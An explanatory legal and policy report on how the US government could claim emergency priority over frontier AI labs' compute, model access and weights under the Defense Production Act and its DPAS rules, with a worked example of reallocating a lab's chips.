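# Emergency priority claims on frontier AI compute and models under the Defense Production Act

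## What an emergency priority claim on an AI lab would be

An emergency priority claim is a government's right, in a defined emergency, to have its orders filled before those of other customers. In the United States, such rights come mainly from the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets federal agencies require suppliers to fill their orders first. A frontier lab, a company that trains and runs the most capable general AI models, is an unfamiliar kind of supplier for this purpose. The claim also takes an unusual form if the government has helped pay for the lab's security and wants priority in return.

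Suppose the Department of Energy pays a third of the cost of a hardened data center for a lab and lends the lab counterintelligence officers. Two years later, hackers working for a foreign state get into the control systems of several power utilities. The department wants the lab's best model to search the utilities' software for flaws around the clock for three weeks, but the lab's chips are busy with paying customers and its own training runs. The department asks to go first. Its agreement with the lab covers walls, guards and network equipment, but not the order in which the lab runs jobs.

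Something fairly close to this happened in spring 2026. Anthropic had given about 50 organizations, including the National Security Agency, access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic proposed to admit about 70 more, the White House objected, citing the risk of misuse. It also objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without degrading the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson answered, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "Compute is not a constraint". Outsiders can hardly settle that disagreement,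 since a lab knows its own spare capacity far better than anyone else does. Other agencies had meanwhile been negotiating to get any access at all, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A priority claim would have let the administration protect its own service without objecting to other users on capacity grounds.

### What a lab has that a government could claim

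The most tangible thing a government could claim is compute, meaning the AI chips and data centers used to train and run models. Chips are somewhat general-purpose, so a government could run its own software on them without using the lab's model. VPA (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, applied this idea in a different setting, proposing that the President use DPA powers to obtain chips for a public cloud. However, labs often rent their compute from cloud companies, so a claim on a lab may also have to cover its cloud provider.

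Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, as distinct from training it. A claim on inference capacity is a claim on a share of the lab's output, perhaps measured in requests or words per hour. The lab keeps operating the machines, and the government receives answers. The claim has to name a model, because capacity on last year's model would be of little use to the utilities in the example. The lab's usage policy sets contractual limits on what customers may do with the model, and priority does not by itself exempt a customer from those limits.

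Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), someone who has the weights needs only two other things to run the model: compute for inference and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. A priority claim makes sense for chip time because each hour given to the government is an hour that someone else loses. It suits weights poorly because copying them to a government facility takes no capacity from customers. The transfer is also hard to undo when the emergency ends, and it creates another place from which a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. RAND's list of attack routes includes less secure extra copies of sensitive data, so a government that had paid to protect the weights could undo some of that protection by demanding a copy.

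Staff time is different again because a government would find it difficult to command a support team, though a lab can promise one. Engineers would have to set up the government's workload, fix it when it fails and adapt the model to unusual tasks. According to a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, weights can be centralized and secured, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Transferring files would not capture that know-how. Engineers can also resign, and the DPA's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts.

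The lab itself also competes for the chips. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of security engineers, expects the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the lab, more than from serving customers, and bases its draft standard on that premise (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). If the group is right, a claim that ranks the government ahead of "other customers" might leave a large part of the lab's compute unaffected.

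### Why a government would pay for a lab's security

Security support means government money, staff, intelligence or facilities given to a lab to protect its weights and systems. The case for it relies on a scale of five security levels that RAND introduced in 2024. SL1 holds off amateurs, and SL5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues picture such an operation as about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion. SL5 exists only as a preliminary draft standard, dated March 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labs can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money.

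The same estimate for SL5 is at least five years, with active help from national security agencies. The task force is more hopeful and wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning they could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Both groups agree that work on the slow parts, such as buildings and hardware, has to start years ahead. Security support therefore takes years, whereas the emergency in which a government would want something in return might last weeks.

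Labs have two reasons not to buy this protection themselves, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security program by Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities in the tens of billions of dollars.

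Cost alone seems a weak argument for public money, given that more than $500 billion has already gone into new AI data centers, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The better argument is that labs cannot buy some of the help. A state can use counterintelligence against foreign infiltration, test a lab's defenses with attack tools that no private firm has, and investigate a job applicant's foreign contacts and finances more deeply than an ordinary employer can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5, or whether labs will need classified contracts or new legal authority.

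The RAND levels, the five-year estimate and the call for a national program are not three independent judgments, because Nevo is also a senior author of the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments, and their paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Still, nobody in this literature claims that a lab could reach SL5 quickly and alone, and the draft standard, which lab security staff helped shape, acknowledges that the private approach may fall short.

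On this account, the public's return on security support is the prevention of thefts. A priority claim would be a further return, but those who propose security support have mostly not asked for one. Gekker and colleagues describe five forms of partnership: secure facilities, shared expertise, joint research, regulation and direct funding. None of them, as described, includes a right to be served first. Nevo comes closer and suggests that prototype facilities built by the Defense or Energy Department could serve as "emergency" secure sites for models found after training to be critical. But the emergency there is the model's need for protection, and the government provides the service. In Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale facilities outright, so it could decide who is served first when it sets the terms for a lab to use them.

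### Priority, allocation, requisition and purchase

Discussions of AI and emergency powers tend to conflate four things a government can do. Suppose a lab can supply 100 units of inference a day, customers have booked 95, and the government needs 20.

Under ordinary procurement, the government is like any other buyer. It gets the 5 spare units and waits for the rest, unless it offers enough money for someone else to give up theirs.

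Priority changes the order of service. The lab supplies the government's 20 units first, and the customers who had booked 95 share the remaining 80. The government still pays, and the lab still owns and runs its machines. Priority has no effect when there is enough for everyone. William Russell of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explained in his testimony *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025) that a priority order takes preference over others only if the contractor cannot meet all its delivery dates.

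Allocation goes further, because the government directs how the lab divides its capacity and can favor users other than itself. It might assign 20 units to the department and 30 to hospitals and power utilities, and leave the lab free to sell the other 50. In a requisition, the government takes the property itself. It might seize a data hall holding a fifth of the chips and run it or hire someone to run it, and it would owe the owner compensation.

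The US government uses priority orders far more often than allocation orders. Russell reported that agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods and services. (The total is approximate because the Defense Department estimated its share from the number of prime contracts it awarded.) In the same seven years, the government issued one allocation order, in April 2020, to control the distribution of scarce medical supplies such as protective equipment during the pandemic. An official who wanted to divide a lab's capacity among users would have very little recent experience to draw on.

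Some demands fit none of the four. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that when the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, it wanted unrestricted military use of the company's technology. That demand concerned the terms of service rather than priority over other customers. According to a Lawfare analysis, compulsion becomes harder to defend in court the further a demand strays from priority access to existing products.

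### The Act in outline

Titles I, III and VII of the DPA are still in force. The others have lapsed, including the one that held the requisition power of 1950. Title I contains the powers of priority and allocation, which the Commerce Department applies to industrial resources through rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). A supplier must normally accept an order that carries a DPAS priority rating, called a rated order, and schedule it first. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand domestic supply. Agencies made 222 investments under it in Russell's seven years, worth about $3.2 billion, and the Defense Department has since requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title VII contains the remaining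 powers, including voluntary agreements, which let competitors plan together for an emergency with limited protection from antitrust law, and a reserve of industry executives willing to enter government service in a crisis. Most of these powers are temporary. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026 when the Congressional Research Service wrote in August, so anyone relying on them should check the current date first.

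The Act's breadth is disputed. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by reading "national defense" ever more broadly. On this view, a claim on AI labs would be one more extension. Supporters could reply that a model that finds flaws in power-grid software is closer to the Act's original purpose than much of what the Act has recently financed.

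### Two routes to a claim

A government can get priority by compulsion or by agreement. The compulsory route is a rated order under Title I. The government can issue one without any earlier relationship with the lab and without having paid for any of the lab's security. The order also applies to a lab that has refused to cooperate, provided that the law covers what the government demands.

The other route is a reserve contract, in which the lab promises in peacetime to supply a stated amount of capacity on activation, the formal decision that requires it to deliver. In return the lab gets payment, business or, in the present case, security support. Airlines make a similar bargain when they pledge aircraft to the military under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The contract binds only labs that sign it, but the parties can settle in advance details that an order issued during a crisis would leave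 open, such as which model the government gets, for how long, and which engineers will be on call.

A signed promise of a lab's inference capacity is worth more to the government, and the lab can charge more for it, if it is doubtful that Title I covers that capacity. If Title I clearly covered it, the government would have little reason to pay for the promise and would do better to spend its money on preparation, which an order cannot produce quickly.

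No known US law ties security support for an AI lab to a priority claim of either kind, although a full search of the statutes and the annual defense bills might find one. The DPA provides funding in Title III and the priority power in Title I, and neither Russell nor the Congressional Research Service describes one as a condition of the other. Title III does permit loans for the "protection" of productive capacity, and a lawyer might argue that this covers a lab's security costs. Two recent proposals are related. Section 1627 of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026, as Gekker and colleagues describe it, would set security requirements for companies that contract with the Defense Department on AI, so a company would take on the security duty by selling to the department. H.R. 5927 would extend DPA authority to designated AI infrastructure projects, according to the American Security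 Project. Its full name, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, suggests that it would help data centers get electricity rather than create a claim on their compute.

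## Checking that the legal power exists and is in force

Before an agency places a priority order with a lab, its lawyers must determine whether the purpose qualifies, whether the Act covers what is being ordered, what the President must find, who may act for him, and whether the Act is in force that day. The lab's lawyers will check the same points for any requirement the agency hasn't met.

### A national defense purpose

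Section 101(a) gives the President the power to require a supplier to put a contract ahead of others if he deems the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defense broadly, covering programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress later added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster law) and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

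The Energy Department's request to search the utilities' software passes this check easily. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health, and power utilities clearly qualify. Emergency preparedness is a second basis, because the Stafford Act's definition covers hazards that people cause.

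More model time for a nuclear weapons laboratory would fit the Act's definition of national defense, but help for the Treasury with a backlog of tax returns would not. "Staying ahead of China in AI" is less clear. The definition covers programs and activities, so an official would have to name the military or homeland security program that needs the model, and a general wish for national advantage might not be enough. The definition is still broad, and administrations have used the Act to speed deliveries of baby formula, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) mentions. Congress itself did a good part of the stretching that Grabow blames on presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists the broader definition first among legislative changes.

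The one precedent for applying the Act to frontier AI is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and on how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement relied on the Act's Title VII power to collect information. It shows that one administration regarded frontier models as a national defense matter, but it is not a precedent for demanding service from a lab.

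### Material, service or facility

The priority power in section 101(a) applies to "contracts or orders" and does not list what the contracts may be for, while the allocation power applies to "materials, services, and facilities". On the text alone, a President acting personally could give priority to almost any kind of contract. In practice, departments place the orders, and the President has delegated the power to them by type of material, service or facility. So whatever a department wants must meet the definition of a material, a service or a facility.

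Rented compute fits the Act's definitions best. Facilities include buildings, other improvements to land, and services relating to their use, so the term covers a data center and the work of running it. The chips are materials, which include articles, components and products. If a lab that rents its data center objects that the cloud company controls the building and the machines, that affects which company should receive the order more than whether the Act applies.

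Most customers reach a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which their software sends requests and gets answers back. Under the Act, services include any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and also effort needed for "other national defense programs and activities". API access probably counts as a service, largely because that last category is so broad. A lab could argue that answering requests automatically involves no "effort", but people keep the system running, and the same argument would exclude much of modern telecommunications.

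It is doubtful whether model weights count as "materials" under the Act. The government's best argument is that they are a "product" or an "item of supply", and that the definition's list need not be complete because it begins with "includes". But a lab that sells only access to its model has never offered the weights as a product. The definition also covers technical information, but only if it is "ancillary" to the use of some other material, as a manual is to a radar set. Weights are hardly ancillary to the chips that run them, since customers pay for time on the chips in order to use the model.

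A demand for the file itself also starts to resemble requisition, a power that ended on 30 June 1953, according to the notes to the official compilation, U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. No court appears to have applied any of these definitions to a model, so the lab's counsel would argue from the text and by analogy.

### What the President must find

Section 101(a) requires a judgment that an ordinary priority order is necessary or appropriate for the national defense and that the supplier is capable of performing it. Section 101(b) adds a stricter test. The President must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

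The Congressional Research Service presents the stricter test as a condition on all use of Title I. If that is right, the President would have to find that frontier inference is scarce before the Energy Department could claim priority over even one customer.

Section 101(b) bars using the section's powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the President makes the required findings. An agency that buys 20 of a lab's 100 daily units for its own use, with priority over other customers, is not controlling general distribution, so it does not need the findings. It probably does need them if it tells the lab how many units go to hospitals, utilities and everyone else.

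Practice supports the narrower reading. Executive Order 13603, the main delegation of these powers, directs department heads to make the section 101(b) finding "when necessary" and submit it for the President's approval, after which they may control general distribution. It would be odd to reserve that step for distribution if every rated order needed it, and agencies could hardly have placed 2.5 million priority orders in seven years if each had required the finding and approval. President Trump made the finding for protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources in March 2020, a few weeks before the government's only recent allocation order.

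Two uncertainties remain. First, if the government placed priority orders with every frontier lab at once and took most of their capacity, the effect on the civilian market would be much like that of an allocation, and a lab could argue that the orders amounted to one. Second, section 101(b) mentions only "material", so the restriction might not cover an API service at all, although the executive order refers to controlling materials "including applicable services".

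A cautious agency could ask for the finding anyway, but it would then need evidence of scarcity. A lab's public statement that compute is no constraint, such as Anthropic's in 2026, is evidence against scarcity.

### Who may act for the President

Executive Order 13603 (2012) divides the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else. The order does not assign AI to any department by name, so chips, data centers and inference fall to Commerce and its DPAS rules.

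A separate part of the order requires a written determination that the program being supported is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others.

In the utilities case, the Energy Department could certify the purpose itself, because protecting the grid is an energy program. The power over the lab's compute would still come from Commerce, whose rules let certain other departments place rated orders on their own. If the targets were hospitals or water systems, Homeland Security would have to make the written determination. The lab's counsel should ask to see the determination, since an order supporting an unapproved program is open to challenge.

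Counsel should also look for newer delegations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, presidents gave some of the Act's powers to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage them, which may have confused other agencies. A president facing an AI emergency could quickly make a similar delegation, perhaps to an office that has never placed a rated order.

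### Whether the Act is in force

Congress has renewed the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times since 1950. It missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and most of the powers lapsed until November, when P.L. 119-37 extended them to 30 January 2026. Further extensions moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 and then to 11 December 2026, when the government's stopgap funding also ends. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had not finished full-year funding or the annual defense bill, either of which could carry another extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed a further stopgap into January or March 2027 among the likely outcomes.

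During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025), a note by lawyers at the firm Haynes Boone. Rated contracts signed before the lapse continued, because the sunset clause protects "the carrying out of" existing obligations. The same rules would apply to a claim on a lab if Congress let the authority lapse again.

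The difficult case is an indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contract, under which the agency agrees terms once and then orders as needs arise. Ramish and colleagues think agencies could "arguably" keep placing rated orders during a lapse under an IDIQ contract that already carried a rating. Inference suits this kind of contract well because customers buy it in varying amounts over time. If the Energy Department had signed a rated IDIQ contract with the lab before the lapse, it could try to order its three weeks of model time during the lapse, but the lab could object that each order is a new use of an expired power. Without such a contract, the department would have no rated order to argue about.

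Sections 104, 707, 708 and 721 of the Act never expire. The Congressional Research Service lists them by their US Code numbers instead. Section 707 shields a supplier from liability for complying with the Act, section 708 allows voluntary agreements among competitors, and section 721 covers the review of foreign investments. Under section 104, nothing in the Act authorizes wage or price controls unless Congress approves them first. Without that approval, an agency could not use the Act to impose a general cap on what labs charge for inference.

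During a lapse, a lab could wrongly assume that section 707 protects it because that section remains in force. Section 707 protects compliance with an order issued under the Act. If a lab displaced customers at an official's request when the official had no power to issue an order, it would have only its own contracts to rely on.

If the Act lapses, military agencies can fall back on other statutes, but civilian agencies mostly cannot. During an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, which spanned the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush kept defense orders moving under other laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. That section covers "articles or materials" bought for the armed forces or for the nuclear program that the Energy Department now runs. It fits an API service poorly and the defense of private utilities even worse. A lapse would therefore most weaken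 the government's powers in the sort of civilian emergency where a claim on a lab's model is easiest to justify.

### The bill to require an emergency

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), introduced by Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio with cosponsors from both parties, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and change its Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0. *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the bill tracker wtfvote.us, dates the vote to 4 March and the filing of the committee's report to 15 April, while the Congressional Research Service dates both to 15 April.

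According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. This would substantially protect labs, because an agency could no longer demand priority in ordinary times.

The bill's wording may not end nonemergency use of the priority power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the text as reported, puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings and under the same opening words about general distribution. If those words limit the findings to controls on general distribution, they limit the emergency condition in the same way, and an agency could still place a priority order for its own needs with no emergency declared. The bill also keeps the phrase in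 section 101(d) that requires agencies to write rules for using the priority power in "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". Congress would have little reason to keep that phrase if it meant to abolish nonemergency use. The sponsors may well have intended what the Congressional Research Service describes, but they would need to move the condition to section 101(a) to be sure.

The bill would change the standard for every priority order by striking "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the President would have to deem an order necessary. Because the word "deem" leaves that judgment to him, a court would probably defer to it, but an agency with a workable alternative, such as another lab with spare capacity, would find the order harder to justify. The bill limits orders that control general distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the President reports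 to Congress that it is essential. It also raises the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier lab.

Even on the broader reading, the emergency condition might not restrain a President much. In April 2026 President Trump cited a national energy emergency he had already declared when he issued five determinations releasing Title III money for energy projects, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*. Title III is a different power, but a President could cite an existing emergency for Title I in the same way. The national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad, which President Obama declared in 2015 and his successors renewed, seems to fit the utilities case well. However, the bill requires that the powers be used to "address" the emergency, which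 would rule out a purely nominal connection.

AI appears in the bill mainly as a subject for study. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would examine how AI and five other fields affect national defense. Another clause would let agencies waive regulations to speed purchases of "critical technologies" under Title I. That clause could affect a lab more, depending on which rules an agency waived.

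The bill has not become law, and its best chance of doing so in 2026 seems to have passed. In June, Davidson (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defense authorization bill, H.R. 8800, through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. French Hill, the chairman of the Financial Services Committee, filed a much shorter amendment under the same title (Hill, 2026). It would extend the Act by changing "2026" to "2031" in the sunset clause, and the visible part of it does not change Title I. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also extend the Act to 2031.

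The House adopted a large package of amendments by voice vote, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The package included a Hill amendment reauthorizing the Act, apparently this one. The two Davidson amendments in the package concern threat networks in the Western Hemisphere and dietary supplements for soldiers, not the Act.

The House passed the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own version since a procedural vote failed on 14 July, and committee staff are negotiating a compromise, as Greenberg Traurig reported. The defense bill and H.R. 7688 will both expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027. Any new attempt to limit Title I would then begin in committees led by Democrats, who won both chambers in November.

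## Placing a priority order for computing capacity

If Title I is in force and covers the purpose, an agency claims priority by sending the supplier a rated order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (DPAS) sets out the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs DPAS, amended the rules in August 2024, mainly to clarify them. The examples in the rules concern aircraft, radar sets and navigation systems, so applying the rules to compute takes some interpretation.

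### Who places the order

Commerce has authorized five agencies to place rated orders: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration. It can authorize others case by case, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*, these can include owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The power utilities could therefore order the model time themselves if the Energy or Homeland Security Department first determined that this served the national defense and Commerce then gave permission.

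Every rating includes a symbol for the approved program that the order supports. The obvious symbol for the utilities is N7, critical infrastructure protection and restoration, but Commerce's list assigns N7 to Homeland Security. The Energy Department has its own symbols for domestic energy programs, but those are for projects that maximize energy supplies, and Commerce must first find that the item is scarce. So although the Energy Department can certify the purpose, it would probably do better to have Homeland Security place the order, or to get Commerce's written permission to use N7. It could settle this long before an emergency.

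### What the order must contain

A rated order needs four elements: a priority rating, a delivery date or dates, an authorized person's signature, and a statement both that the order is rated and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules. If any element is missing, the supplier may not accept the order as it stands and should ask for a complete one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024).

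The rating combines the program symbol with a rank, DO or DX. DX orders go before DO orders, which go before unrated orders, and orders of the same rank have equal priority. At present only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves the use of DX, so the order for the utilities would be DO-N7. That would put it ahead of every commercial customer, but perhaps not ahead of the military. Russell found that the Defense Department places a rating on all its procurement contracts, so a lab that sells to the department under such a contract probably has a DO order already.

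"Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates. For a service, the natural equivalent is a start date, an end date and a daily amount, such as 12,000 chips from 1 to 30 March, or a stated number of requests per hour on a named model. A promise of "priority whenever the department needs it" contains no date. A rated framework contract can omit dates, but each later order under it must include them. That order counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it, not from the date of the original contract. This strengthens the lab's objection to new orders placed while the Act has lapsed.

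An agency that is already a customer can add a rating to its existing order. The Department of Health and Human Services did this with an order for respirator masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The priority applies from the date the supplier receives the change, not the date of the original order.

An agency may not use a rating to get more than it needs or to get it sooner than necessary. If 8,000 chips would search the utilities' software in three weeks, the agency cannot order 12,000. Outsiders would find it hard to check such an estimate, and the agency might too, since it may have to ask the lab how many chips the job takes. Writing the order in requests per hour partly avoids the problem, because the lab then works out how many chips to use.

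### The lab or the cloud company

An agency that wants answers from a lab's model should place the order with the lab, because a cloud company can supply the model only if it resells access. If the agency wants chips to run its own software, it should order from a company that rents them out, usually a cloud company. A lab that has never rented out bare chips could refuse the order because it does not perform that service.

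A rated order placed with the cloud company could still reduce the lab's computing capacity. Suppose the lab rents 30,000 chips under an unrated lease. The remaining months of the lease are a service that the cloud company has yet to deliver, so a rated order for chips could oblige the company to divert some of the lab's chips. The lab would have some protection if it were using those chips to fill a rated order of the same or higher rank, because it would have passed that order's rating on to the cloud company.

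Whether DPAS binds a supplier depends on where the supplier operates, regardless of who owns it. DPAS covers a foreign company's data center in Virginia but not an American company's data center in Norway. A lab could therefore keep serving ordinary customers from chips abroad while it gives the government its chips in the United States, if its contracts and export rules allow that.

Agencies also may not use DPAS for communications services subject to Executive Order 13618, a 2012 order that assigns responsibility for national security and emergency communications. The Code of Federal Regulations does not mention cloud computing in this exclusion. The exclusion seems best read as covering the network link to a data center but not the processing inside. A cloud company that sells both in one package could claim that the exclusion covers the whole package, so a careful agency would order them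 separately.

Electricity falls under the Energy Department and cooling water under the Defense Department, not Commerce, so a DPAS rating on inference does not entitle the data center to more of either.

### Accepting or refusing

A supplier must normally accept a rated order, and it may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. Fifteen working days is three weeks in an ordinary office, which is as long as the utilities' whole job. (The rules define a working day as any day the recipient is open for business, so the period may be shorter for a lab that sells access every day of the week.)

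An agency can shorten the response period if it places the order for emergency preparedness and includes an extra statement with a deadline. The deadline can be as short as six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or twelve if it is imminent. An attack that has already reached the utilities' control systems would justify the six-hour deadline. If an official forgets the statement, the agency could lose most of the three weeks waiting for a response.

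A supplier must reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the specified date, but it may not reject one because of conflicts with unrated or lower-ranked orders. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with a DX order it has already accepted. In each case, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

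There are also grounds on which a supplier may refuse if it chooses, provided that it does not discriminate among customers:

- The customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes or provides the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The customer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply to the US government.
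- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department order or rule under the Act.

A lab sells inference every day, so it can hardly claim that it does not perform it. It has a better argument about training capacity, which many labs have never sold. If a supplier has sold some of an item that it otherwise keeps for itself, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. The lab's obligation therefore depends heavily on how the item is defined. If the item is inference, the limit does not apply, because the lab sells it routinely. If the item is chip time, a lab that used 40% of its chip time for customers could argue that it must accept rated orders only up to that share.

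### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 100,000 identical chips, of which 60,000 are training a new model and 40,000 are reserved for inference. Of the inference chips, 5,000 serve a DO order, 27,000 serve unrated customers and 8,000 are idle. The lab then receives a DX order for 12,000 inference chips for 30 days.

The lab must change its schedule only as far as the rated order requires. It uses the 8,000 idle chips and takes 4,000 from unrated customers, who lose about 15% of their capacity. The DO customer loses nothing, because a DX order displaces a DO order only if the supplier cannot meet both.

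Now suppose that no chips are idle because unrated customers are using all 35,000. The DX order takes 12,000 of them, or about 34%, and the DO customer is again unaffected. The unrated customers finish with 23,000 chips in both cases, but they lose three times as many in this one.

Finally, suppose the lab would rather disrupt its researchers' work than its customers'. DPAS does not specify which unrated work a supplier must give up, so the lab can take all 12,000 chips from the training run.

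| Use of chips | Before, with 8,000 idle | After | Before, with none idle | After, customers cut | After, training cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX order | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| DO order | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unrated customers | 27,000 | 23,000 | 35,000 | 23,000 | 35,000 |
| Idle | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 |

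If the run can continue on 48,000 chips at a proportionally lower speed, it loses six days' work over the month. If it needs all 60,000, it stops for 30 days, and the lab has to find another use for the remaining 48,000.

Whether the government can insist on the training chips is a harder question. It does not arise in the cases above, because the lab can fill the DX order from inference chips alone. But if the DX order were for 38,000 chips, the unrated customers' 35,000 would not be enough, and the last 3,000 would have to come from the training run or the DO customer. If the training chips count as available, the lab can and must fill both rated orders; otherwise, the DO customer loses 3,000 of its 5,000 chips.

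The lab could argue that training is not an order, and that capacity it has only used for itself falls under the own-use ground for refusal. The government could reply that a supplier must schedule its "operations", not just its sales, to fill rated orders. DPAS also applies to deliveries from one division of a company to another, which suggests that a lab's research division has no more priority than an outside customer with an unrated order. The government's argument seems somewhat stronger, at least for chips that the lab regularly moves between training and inference. Commerce could settle the matter by issuing a directive, which would require the lab to take or stop a specific action and would outrank even DX orders unless it provides otherwise.

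If two orders of the same rank conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required date. If the dates are the same, the order that arrived earlier goes first. This works well for a factory that ships finished goods but less well for a service that runs for a month, because an order that starts on 1 March could hold the chips until the 30th while an equally urgent one due to start on the 2nd waits. The lab or either customer could then ask the government to intervene.

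A change to an order can also restart the acceptance process. If the agency extends its 30 days to 60 and this significantly alters the lab's schedule, the lab treats the amended order as new and decides again whether to accept or reject it. The lab would have to refuse the extension if it had meanwhile promised the same chips to another DX customer.

### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill that order. The rating continues down the supply chain, so the lab's cloud company and the cloud company's repair contractor also give the work priority. Each order must carry all four elements. A company may leave the rating off an order below $125,000 or half of the government's simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is higher, but only if it can get delivery in time without the rating.

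The duty covers services, so a lab that needs 5,000 more chips for a month can order cloud capacity under the government's rating. Buying the chips is harder because a company needs specific permission to use a rating for production equipment, which under DPAS means capital equipment that costs $2,500 or more and lasts over a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists computers "when not used as production items" as needing permission. An AI chip in a lab's data center almost certainly falls into one of these categories.

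Unlike most industrial goods, computing time also can't be stored. A manufacturer can fill a rated order from stock and then use a DO rating to replace the stock, if it places the replacement order within 90 days. A lab has no such stock, so any chip hours it gives the government are hours that it or its customers would have used that day.

The Defense Department cannot use DPAS to compel companies abroad, but it has arrangements with 16 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, that let it ask companies there for priority delivery. The 2024 rules did not list Taiwan, where contract manufacturers make most of the advanced AI chips.

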